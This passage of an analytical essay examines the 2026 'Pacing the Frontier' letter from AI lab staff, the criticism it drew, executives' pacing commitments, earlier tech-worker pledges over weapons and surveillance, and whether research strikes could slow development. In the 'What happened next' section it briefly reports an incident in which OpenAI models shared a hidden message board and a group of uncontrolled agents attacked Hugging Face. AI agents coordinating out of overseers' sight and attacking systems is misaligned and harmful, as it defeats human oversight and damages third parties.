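| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn's totals depend on what people write in their profiles, and they include staff outside research, such as salespeople and lawyers. If only a quarter of the 10,473 people at OpenAI did technical work, and all the signers came from that quarter, about 13% of them would have signed. But the list of signers that akrolsmir copied also includes recruiters, account executives and a content producer. For Google, the signer count and the LinkedIn total may not cover the same group. The list gives most signers'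 employer simply as "Google" and includes someone from its cloud business, while 10,219 is far too few people to be the whole company.

Who signed may matter more than how many people signed. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on senior people and that much more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed. At least six of the OpenAI signers have "pretraining" in their job titles, so the list includes some of the people whose work a pledge would need to stop. Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before resigning from Anthropic.

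Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta employed 1,116 of the first 1,134 signers, and Anthropic alone employed nearly half. Mowshowitz found xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, conspicuously missing. Its absence would have blocked the May 2026 pledge.

### Why the wording was so mild

Mowshowitz attributes the support to a few choices of wording. The signers asked for preparation, so people could join them without believing it was already time to slow down. They wrote of "pacing" development, a word with less history than "pause" or "shutdown". They described the danger in general terms, without mentioning human extinction.

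As a result, people who disagreed about whether to slow AI development could sign the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, opposes stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause, but called this the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures work, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but considers it negligent not to have a plan for one.

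Peter Wildeford, who heads policy at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they want to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, but do not want a pause now. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, said that staff had urged the government to slow AI down, so an outsider could easily think they had agreed on more than they had.

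Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too soft. It opens with the claim that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares objected that experts are arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it at once, and it would look bad for the engineers to begin a joint statement by promising better commutes.

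Soares argued that the public would understand other phrases differently from the signers. Readers would take "emerging risks" to mean problems like the recent hacking, while many signers had in mind machines that replace humanity. Asking for time to develop "security measures" and "strengthen oversight" suggests that ordinary precautions could work, but Soares expects them to be useless once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. The sentence already said only that society "may need" the option to buy time, so Soares thought it could just as well call this an option to stop before automated research ran out of control.

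Mowshowitz agreed with much of Soares's criticism. He thought the opening sentence was the weakest in the statement, and he preferred Soares's sentence about stopping to the one the signers used. But he thought Soares's version would have lost them a lot of signatures. He defended the ambiguity about risk as deliberate, because someone who fears extinction and someone who fears cyberattacks can both support getting ready. In his view, security and oversight are needed but may not be enough, and it is easier to get people to agree on that before arguing about the rest. Soares had also called the reference to "work already underway" to monitor new models an attempt to pretend that things were under control. Mowshowitz took it as a pitch to the White House, which he thought was more likely to extend its own policy than to adopt someone else's.

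They disagree about what such a letter is for. If it is meant to tell the public how worried the researchers are, Soares is right that it understates their worry, and the signers' own comments support this. But more signatures may help more than blunter wording if the aim is to get a reluctant administration to start preparing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing, which was to create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Mild wording serves that purpose less well, because a Google researcher who reads the list learns that 350 people at OpenAI want the option of slowing down, but not how many would use it.

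### A petition that management signed

The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, as did Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders. OpenAI and Anthropic then officially endorsed it. Both companies had already raised similar ideas. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed.

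OpenAI may have helped write the text. Axios reported Altman as saying that the company helped shape the petition's language, but a later Axios article, *AI's manifesto war*, credits OpenAI researchers instead. The difference matters because employees who sign a text that their company helped write are supporting its lobbying as well as organising with colleagues. Altman had meanwhile been talking to the White House about the same tools, and wanted government, rather than any one company, to make the decision to slow down.

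For most staff at these two labs, signing meant agreeing in public with their employer. It was less comfortable at Meta, where chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained, on the day the company's chief scientist signed, that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Nearly a quarter of the first signers withheld their names even though their employers mostly approved, perhaps because they worried about future employers or online abuse.

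Earlier joint letters put employees more clearly at odds with management. In 2024 a small group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that they accused OpenAI of using hardball tactics to keep workers quiet, including agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company. Platformer also found their specific allegations about safety thin. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, offered only one, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

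In February 2026, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its AI be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the Pentagon was then negotiating with both companies, so the signers were pressing their own employers to reject terms that the companies might have accepted.

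*Pacing the Frontier* had several times as many signers as that letter and asked much less of their employers. A reader of Mowshowitz's commentary thought this made it weak. The reader argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, and that the best example is the letter OpenAI's staff sent their board to get Altman reinstated. *Pacing the Frontier*, in this reader's view, was trying to change the policy of a government that does not want to share control of a military technology with international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed, saying that politicians know they cannot judge the technology themselves, so a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify doing things they would otherwise avoid.

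The executives' signatures serve that purpose because they make it harder to dismiss the worry as coming from a disgruntled minority. They also make the letter weak evidence of employee power, since nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had to overcome management resistance to sign it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Critics suspect that the biggest AI labs exaggerate the danger of AI to obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* says that critics make this accusation whenever large labs write about safety, but that it is unproven.

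There are two good answers, but neither is complete. First, the signers asked for no licence, test or fee, so nothing in their request would burden a small company. Second, a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leading labs before anyone else and give the companies behind them time to catch up. However, the signers left the design of the tools open, and the companies whose executives signed are best placed to influence it. A badly designed limit could keep the leaders ahead by preventing others from reaching them.

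A related suspicion is that the labs want mild rules now to avoid harsh ones later. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, with Senator Bernie Sanders pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. The companies' lobbying partly supports this suspicion. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accuses technology companies of a long history of announcing one position and paying lobbyists to pursue the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would have had reason to welcome those audits, so fighting them looks more like an attempt to avoid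 regulation.

But employees may have different motives from their company. Coxon signed in July and in September gave up all his Anthropic shares to leave, an odd choice for someone trying to help the company compete. And even if every executive signed out of self-interest, the world would still lack a way to slow AI development in an emergency.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a simpler accusation: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers had anticipated this by citing the competitive pressure on each lab. Critics who doubt that China would slow down raise a separate problem for any lab that stops. However, a lab can still do some things on its own despite competition. Schulman said on signing that the labs should start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

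### What happened next

Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that OpenAI slowed its frontier model work in August because of safety concerns. The hacking incident explains the slowdown better than the letter does. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer.

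On 3 September the sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California took up the signers' language in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on the labs to immediately set up a jointly negotiated "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The employees had asked the government to help because the companies could not manage alone. The legislators also wanted government action, but they asked the companies to begin because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

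The companies' largest move came on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and set out a plan:

- Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
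- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Within nine hours, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly supported Amodei's position. Musk had previously stayed out of the industry's calls for a slowdown, so xAI's absence from the July list no longer matched its owner's public stance. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops.

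Amodei linked to the letter when using the phrase "pacing the frontier", so the letter at least supplied that phrase. But Amodei gave two other reasons for the change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of uncontrolled agents might do. ABC News reports that the executives agreed after Coxon's warning. The letter, the attack and the resignation all happened within two months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

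The commitments were also modest. Evaluators can check whether a lab is keeping a promise to slow down, but they do not slow development themselves. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The parts of the plan that would limit speed depend on rivals and governments. Amodei considered a limit on self-improving AI harder to negotiate with other countries than a ban on using AI to make biological weapons or an agreement to test models before release.

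The administration was unreceptive. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", because China would not. On the night of Amodei's essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". When reporters asked President Trump the next day about the executives' calls for a slowdown, he allowed that the country could have guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

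The signers had addressed the government and asked nothing of the companies, but by mid-September they had seen more movement from the companies. The fears Mills reported inside OpenAI and Anthropic in November suggest that this did not reassure many of the signers' colleagues.

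## Have pledges to refuse harmful AI work been kept?

Since 2016, several groups of researchers and engineers have gone further than the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* by publicly pledging to refuse certain work. They objected to weapons and surveillance rather than to the speed of AI development, but their pledges are the closest precedent for those that lab employees are now considering.

### The Never Again pledge

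During his first presidential campaign, Donald Trump promised a database to monitor Muslims in the United States. In December 2016, a month after he won, American tech workers responded with the Never Again pledge. Signers promised not to help build databases that the US government could use to target people by race, religion or national origin, and to press their companies to cut back on collecting sensitive data. If they found an employer misusing data, they would work with colleagues to try to stop it, then speak out in public, and they would resign rather than take part.

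About 60 people had signed the Never Again pledge on the day it came out, and nearly 3,000 had signed by the time it closed, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation. Volunteers checked the signatures by hand. The organisers explain in *About the pledge organizers* that they asked for specific actions because empty gestures can keep people from doing anything substantial. They also thought people were more likely to follow through on a decision they had announced publicly. Publicity was the only means of enforcement, since signers invited their peers to hold them to account but nobody was assigned to check whether they kept their word.

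Within days of the pledge, Apple, Google and Uber said they would not help build a Muslim registry. The ACLU credits the activism for this, but it was not a neutral judge, because it had by then hired the pledge's lead organiser, Leigh Honeywell. The companies also faced wider public pressure, since executives from ten large tech firms had met Trump the day after the pledge appeared. They gave up little by refusing, because the government had not asked them to build anything. The first Trump administration never created the registry, so signers did not have to choose between refusing to build it and keeping their jobs.

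The pledge was harder to apply to deportations. In its opening lines, signers refused to "facilitate mass deportations", and immigration enforcement did expand under Trump, but none of the specific commitments mentions deportation. The closest is the promise to resign rather than take part in a misuse of data that the signer considered illegal or unethical. An engineer whose company sold ordinary cloud storage to an immigration agency could have argued either way about whether this promise applied, and the pledge named nobody to decide.

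### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean research university, opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Korean media reported that the centre would work on unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organised a boycott by more than 50 researchers in 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field.

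Their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) was much more precise than most pledges. The signers would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They did not ask KAIST to give up military research. Walsh thought clearing minefields, for example, was a perfect job for a robot.

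KAIST replied within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president denied any intention of building such weapons. Walsh had ended the boycott by 9 April, so the signers had little time to turn down any invitations.

The signers got exactly what they had asked for, but it is unclear whether they changed what KAIST did. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reports that the centre stayed open under a promise not to develop killer robots. If the president's denial was true and the university had no such project, the boycott only put that promise on record. If the denial was false, the signers had no way to find out, and their letter had not asked for inspections.

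The signers also risked much less than lab employees do. A Google engineer who refuses to work with Google loses their job, but none of the signers worked for KAIST, so it could not fire them, and they could easily find other collaborators. KAIST had more to lose than they did, because a research university depends on the goodwill of foreign academics.

### The autonomous weapons pledge

That summer the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, asked people and organisations to make a much broader promise. Signers of its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed when the institute announced the pledge in July (Future of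 Life Institute, 2018), and the list has since grown to 5,218 signatures. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its three founders and Elon Musk signed as individuals.

The pledge has no end date, no monitoring, no penalty and no procedure for deciding whether a signer has broken it. For several years this hardly mattered to DeepMind, because its owner, Google, had publicly committed not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google made this commitment after the 2018 staff protest over Project Maven.

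Google dropped that commitment in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, one of the three founders who had signed the pledge, announced the change with another executive. Lovely recounts that a journalist asked Hassabis whether this was a compromise so that DeepMind could keep pursuing artificial general intelligence. Hassabis said no and pointed to geopolitical uncertainty, adding that people could no longer take it for granted that democratic values would win. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

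It is unclear whether DeepMind has broken its promise. Deleting a rule against weapons is not the same as building one, and nobody has shown that Gemini controls a weapon that picks its own targets. A Google spokeswoman said in April that the company still believed AI should not be used for autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". But the signers had also promised not to *support* such weapons, because there were no laws against them. A contract that permits any lawful use therefore relies on laws that the signers said did not exist. If the Pentagon did use Gemini to control such a weapon, it would do so on a classified network, where the other signers could not see it.

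The pledge may still be formally intact, but it did not stop DeepMind's owner from agreeing to terms under which someone could break it. Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, accepted similar terms.

The union drive at Google DeepMind began when Google abandoned its own rule, according to *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026). One employee said the old principles were "a big part" of the decision to join the company. But staff did not ask Google to recognise their unions until May 2026, more than a year after Google dropped the rule and a week after the Pentagon deal.

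### We Will Not Be Divided

The Pentagon had already sought similar terms from Anthropic, which refused them in February 2026 because they did not rule out mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had previously used only for firms tied to hostile governments.

In a letter supporting Anthropic, "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI staff asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing permission for those two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Nearly 1,000 people at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI eventually signed, according to Lovely.

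The signers believed that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. If Google's executives expect OpenAI to give in, they can conclude that holding out would lose Google a contract and some goodwill in Washington without keeping AI from the Pentagon. OpenAI's executives can reason the same way about Google. The Pentagon then only has to persuade each company that the other is about to accept its terms, not that the terms are acceptable. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* quotes the signers as writing that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They hoped to defeat it by showing each company how many people at the other objected.

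This diagnosis was sensible, but the letter supplied the wrong information. Executives sign contracts, and a Google executive who read the list could learn what some of OpenAI's engineers wanted, but not what Sam Altman would do or how the engineers would respond if he went ahead. The engineers had not promised to resign, strike or refuse anything, so strictly speaking they had no pledge to keep.

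OpenAI soon took Anthropic's place. Google followed in late April, and the Pentagon confirmed deals with seven companies: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. Anthropic alone bore the penalty for refusing, which is what the signers had wanted to prevent.

The companies could reply that they still oppose the two uses named in the letter. But the word "lawful" matters because, as Dario Amodei explained in a leaked memo that Lovely quotes, the Pentagon can legally buy private data about Americans, including their movements, and use AI to build profiles of them. Amodei also wrote that near the end of the negotiations, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about analyzing data acquired in bulk. If that limit matters so much to the Pentagon, a statement of values is a poor substitute for it.

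More than 600 Google employees sent a stricter letter before the deal, asking the company to reject all classified work. In a passage Andrias quotes, they argued that nothing less could guarantee that Google's AI would stay out of harmful uses. Rejecting all classified work would have solved the problem of secrecy, since outsiders can sometimes learn that a classified contract exists even if they never learn what the customer does with it. But this letter also set out no consequence if Google ignored it.

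### Did anyone hold a research strike?

After these letters failed, DeepMind staff in Britain began to talk about a research strike, or holding back improvements to Gemini. The idea partly reflects how military AI has changed. Engineers could decline to join Project Maven because it was a separate project, but the Pentagon now buys access to the same general model that everyone else uses. A software developer at DeepMind told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that some colleagues do worthy work such as predicting the weather, but that Israel can use the same models to analyse drone footage.

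This limits the value of an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which the staff also demanded. Such a right would protect an employee assigned to a targeting system, but it would do little for a researcher who makes Gemini better at understanding video, since that work isn't labeled as military and serves every customer. The researcher would have to stop improving Gemini to be sure of not helping the Pentagon.

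A research strike would be hard for managers to detect, because they can't easily tell whether researchers are withholding ideas or just haven't had any yet. But the strikers would have the same trouble checking on each other. A researcher could claim to be on strike while quietly making an improvement that earns a promotion, whereas everyone can see who crosses the picket line in an ordinary strike. A research strike therefore depends on trust even more than a pledge to walk out does, and it probably suits small teams whose members know each other's work. The legal position of partial strikes is another difficulty.

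Accounts from May 2026 differ on how firm the plan for research strikes was. Nolan, citing the CWU, described the strikes as part of the campaign. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that DeepMind staff around the world were "considering" them. The developer who spoke to The National said only that "we would discuss" a research strike if Google ignored concerns raised through the union.

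No research strike had become public by the start of December 2026. Staff had spent the intervening months seeking union recognition instead. DeepMind sent human resources staff but no senior executives to the first recognition meeting, on 1 July, which union officers took as a sign of bad faith. DeepMind said the right people had attended. On 12 November the CWU and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot result would legally bind Google.

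Even a win might not give staff a say over military contracts. Management argues that it would have to negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind engineer who had been active in the union, told Steinhorn that AI companies could not afford strikes, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

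Liguori herself came closest to one. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, by combining sick leave with holiday, and resigned in October. The contract remained in place. However, after she published DeepMind's employment agreement, which bars researchers for life from criticising the company, DeepMind began looking at ways to amend it.

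A secret research strike could of course have taken place without anyone outside finding out. If so, it did not change Google's policy.

### Why some worked

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Employees of both companies wrote an anonymous letter urging them to cancel it, according to *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025). Protests followed, but Google kept the contract. In 2024 it fired 28 protesters according to The National, or 50 according to Lovely.

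| Action | Demand | Could outsiders see a breach? | Penalty for ignoring it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never Again pledge | No databases targeting people by race, religion or national origin | Only if the contract became public | Resignations | Three companies ruled out a registry nobody had ordered |
| KAIST boycott | An assurance from one university president | Not inside the centre | Loss of foreign collaborators | Assurance within hours |
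| Autonomous weapons pledge | No part in lethal autonomous weapons | Rarely | None | Google later accepted terms that leave room for a breach |
| Nimbus letter and protests | Cancel one contract | Yes | Bad publicity | Google kept the contract and fired protesters |
| We Will Not Be Divided | Two limits on military use, at two companies | Contracts yes, uses no | None stated | Both companies signed |

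The KAIST boycott had the best chance of success. KAIST's president could end it with one statement, everyone would know whether he had made it, and the signers had set a consequence if he refused. The Maven protest also had a specific demand, that Google leave a single contract, and several employees resigned over it. The autonomous weapons pledge, by contrast, committed thousands of people and organisations to refuse work on such weapons indefinitely, with no consequence for breaking it.

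But a narrow demand aimed at a known target isn't enough, because the Nimbus protesters had both. In the clearest successes, the organization also gave up little by agreeing. KAIST promised not to do something it said it had never planned, and the tech companies refused to build a registry that nobody had ordered. By contrast, Nimbus was worth over a billion dollars, and a company that refused the Pentagon in 2026 could expect the treatment Anthropic got. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had never had much direct leverage, and had succeeded by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. On this view, a narrow demand helps because it reduces what the company has to give up, and a believable threat helps because it makes refusing more damaging. There are too few cases to say which matters more.

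Staff may also have had more power in 2018. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their position since then. This may be less true of DeepMind's researchers. Steinhorn reports that the lab worries so much about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years. The researchers have not yet used whatever power this gives them, so the failure of their letters doesn't show how much they have.

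### From weapons to slowing development

A demand to slow development would be harder to win in nearly every way. Google can give up a military contract and still sell Gemini to everyone else, but slowing development would hold back Gemini itself. KAIST could give its assurance without waiting for any other university, whereas a lab that slows down alone risks falling behind. The dispute with the Pentagon is the closest parallel to that risk, and the companies did undercut one another in it. But it is weak evidence against conditional pledges, because the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" never made one. They showed that they agreed with each other but did not threaten to act.

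A breach would also be hard to detect. A company signs a contract on a specific date, but AI development speeds up gradually, and a lab can always say its latest model is only a small step beyond the last. Organisers would need to choose something they could check, such as the start of a training run above an agreed size. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September could help, if their terms allow them to tell staff or the public what they find.

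Employees who oppose military work would also not necessarily join an effort to slow AI development. Liguori resigned over what Google's technology does now, and Biddle contrasts her with researchers who have left because they fear that AI will turn against humanity. One current DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States worry more about that danger than about military contracts. The two groups overlap. In her resignation letter, Liguori also called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea". But a union that recruited its members to oppose the arming of Israel could not assume that they would also strike to delay the next version of Gemini.

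In one respect, slowing development should be easier than stopping weapons work. Staff who refuse to work on a weapon need the company to give in, because otherwise it can assign the job to someone else or sell the military an existing model. But if enough of the right people stopped improving Gemini, its development would slow even if Google agreed to nothing, provided Google could not quickly replace them.

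## Would a refusal slow development?

A refusal delays AI only if the people who promised to stop do stop, their company can't replace them, and no other company soon does the same work. There is little direct evidence on any of these conditions because no large group of researchers at a frontier lab has yet stopped work to slow development.

### Would signers give up the money?

Anthropic's stock market listing shows how much money its employees might risk by refusing. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November. Compton (2026) cites an estimate that the company's roughly 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of equity, or about $44 million each on average. Early employees surely hold far more than recent ones, but even a tenth of the average is more than most people earn in a lifetime.

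The listing affects long-serving and recent staff differently. While a company is private, even vested shares can be hard to sell. Once staff can sell on an open market, those with years of vested shares can afford to leave and never work again. Palazzolo raised this possibility in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing. An immediate exodus was unlikely, because insiders still had billions of shares they could not yet sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warns that these shares could weigh on the price over the next year. For recent hires, the listing mainly makes it easier to see how much they would lose by quitting.

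Everyone who holds shares also has a reason not to hurt the company. If a strike knocked 10% off the share price, the average Anthropic employee would lose more than $4 million, whether or not they joined it. Strikers could sell their shares first, but doing so while the plan was secret might count as insider trading. On the other hand, if the company is listed, investors can react before anyone stops work. Some might sell if a pledge website showed the number of signers rising, and the falling share price would put pressure on management.

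Few people have left over safety at great financial cost. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview with Jacob Coxon, notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. Coxon, by contrast, forfeited his Anthropic shares. He urged researchers at the labs to think about what the next few years would feel like, which Fortune (2026) describes as a call to follow his lead. Curi reports that several colleagues endorsed his concerns but stayed at Anthropic. Their staying is discouraging, but it isn't a fair test of a pledge, because Coxon asked people to leave without any assurance that others would join them.

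Some employees say that money would not stop them from refusing to work. Drake Thomas, a researcher at Anthropic, has offered to give up all of their equity for slightly better odds of survival. Such an offer is easier to make when nobody can accept it, and nobody can accept this one from a single person because one resignation would hardly change the odds. A conditional pledge comes closer to the trade Thomas describes. Signers would lose their shares only if hundreds of others stopped work too, so they could weigh their own loss against the effect of the whole stoppage.

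Equity can also influence people who don't want it for themselves. At least one Anthropic employee has pledged half of their equity to charity, and says that holding shares doesn't affect their decisions much. Such a person is less likely to stay at the company out of greed, but may stay because the money could do a lot of good.

Anthropic's growth has probably made a large stoppage harder to organise. It began as a group of researchers who were mainly worried about safety, and former employees say it has struggled at times to keep that culture as it expanded (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Dario Amodei has expressed concern that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The company reportedly uses interviews to check whether candidates are worried enough about AI, but The Next Web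 points out that nobody can really test conviction when the pay is so high.

The people whose absence would matter most may find it easier to leave than the average employee. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks of elite researchers, so some of them may have less unvested equity to lose. They are also the most likely to find another job. But companies can afford to make them enormous counteroffers, and a pledge that depends on 20 such people could fail if management persuaded five of them to stay.

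No sponsor could compensate thousands of people for losing $44 million each, which strengthens the case for short stoppages over resignations. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together in 2023, but Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the episode is weak evidence of how many would leave without such an offer.

### Could the lab replace them?

Suppose a lab's research output is proportional to *L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*), where *L* is its staff, *C* is its computing power, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much research depends on people. Economists often use formulas like this to describe how labour and machinery together produce goods. The figures that follow are illustrative, since nobody knows the right value of *a* for any lab.

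If 20% of the staff stop work and the computers keep running, *L* falls to 0.8 of its former level. With *a* at 0.4, output falls to 0.8^0.4, or about 0.915 of what it was. Research is about 8.5% slower, so after three months the lab is about 8 days behind. If AI does most of the work and *a* is only 0.1, research is about 2% slower and the lab is about 2 days behind.

| Share of staff who stop | Slowdown if *a* = 0.4 | Days lost in three months | Slowdown if *a* = 0.1 | Days lost in three months |
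|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.5% | 8 | 2% | 2 |
| 50% | 24% | 22 | 7% | 6 |
| 90% | 60% | 55 | 21% | 19 |

If a small share of staff stop work, development slows by less than that share, because the remaining staff each have more computing power and can drop the least promising projects. Each further departure slows development more than the one before, which is why raising participation from 50% to 90% matters so much.

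The true value of *a* could lie well outside this range. One analyst guessed in July 2026 that Anthropic's overall research would go twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. That implies an *a* of about 0.55 in this formula, so a 20% stoppage would delay progress by 11 days. A respondent to the May 2026 pledge raised the possibility that progress depends mainly on computing power and training data. In that case *a* is close to zero, and even a mass walkout would do little directly to slow it.

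The formula's most serious flaw is that it treats all staff as interchangeable. A lab could lose many of its salespeople without delaying a model, while a few researchers may be the only people who know why a large training run keeps failing and how to fix it. If the 20% who stop had been doing 60% of the useful research, the slowdown would rise from 8.5% to 31% when *a* is 0.4, or 28 days in three months. When *a* is 0.1, it would still be 8 days.

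Even this adjustment may be too small. In the formula, more computing power can always partly make up for missing people, but if nobody who remains can carry out an essential stage of training, the model is delayed. A pledge that counts signatures at each lab doesn't account for this. Organisers who wanted to cause delay would do better to set a separate threshold for the teams that matter most, such as pretraining, although members of a small team would find it harder to stay anonymous.

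The calculation also leaves out the company's response. The company could move staff from other projects, recruit from competitors or, in many cases under American law, permanently replace strikers. The Next Web observes that constant departures already interrupt projects and force labs to pay twice for the same small circle of people. One lab can solve this problem by hiring from another, but not if researchers at every lab stop work at once. This is a strong reason to organise across companies, even if nobody cares which lab is ahead.

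A company might later make up some of the time lost to a refusal. New chips would keep arriving during the stoppage, and researchers could return with ideas they had while away, so a three-month halt might delay the next model by less than three months.

### What happened when people left?

Labs have survived heavy turnover before. The seven people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic knew a lot about building large models, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT less than two years later. More recently, Meta spent heavily to recruit leading researchers for its superintelligence group, but several soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' article on the talent wars.

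So many people were leaving xAI in early 2026 that Axios (2026) joked in February about how hard it was to keep up with the announcements. It's difficult to tell how the departures affected the company's work. Grok 4.20, which xAI released at about the same time, was still its best-rated model in May, when it ranked slightly below Meta's best and several months behind OpenAI's. But staff must have done most of the work on Grok 4.20 before the departures, and SpaceX took over xAI during the same period, which could also explain later changes.

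None of these cases closely resembles a collective refusal. People left in small groups or over several weeks, and many of them joined another AI company. The cases show that a lab can cope with losing some of its best people when it is free to hire others, but not what would happen if a large share of researchers stopped work on the same day and researchers elsewhere refused to replace them.

### Is this power disappearing?

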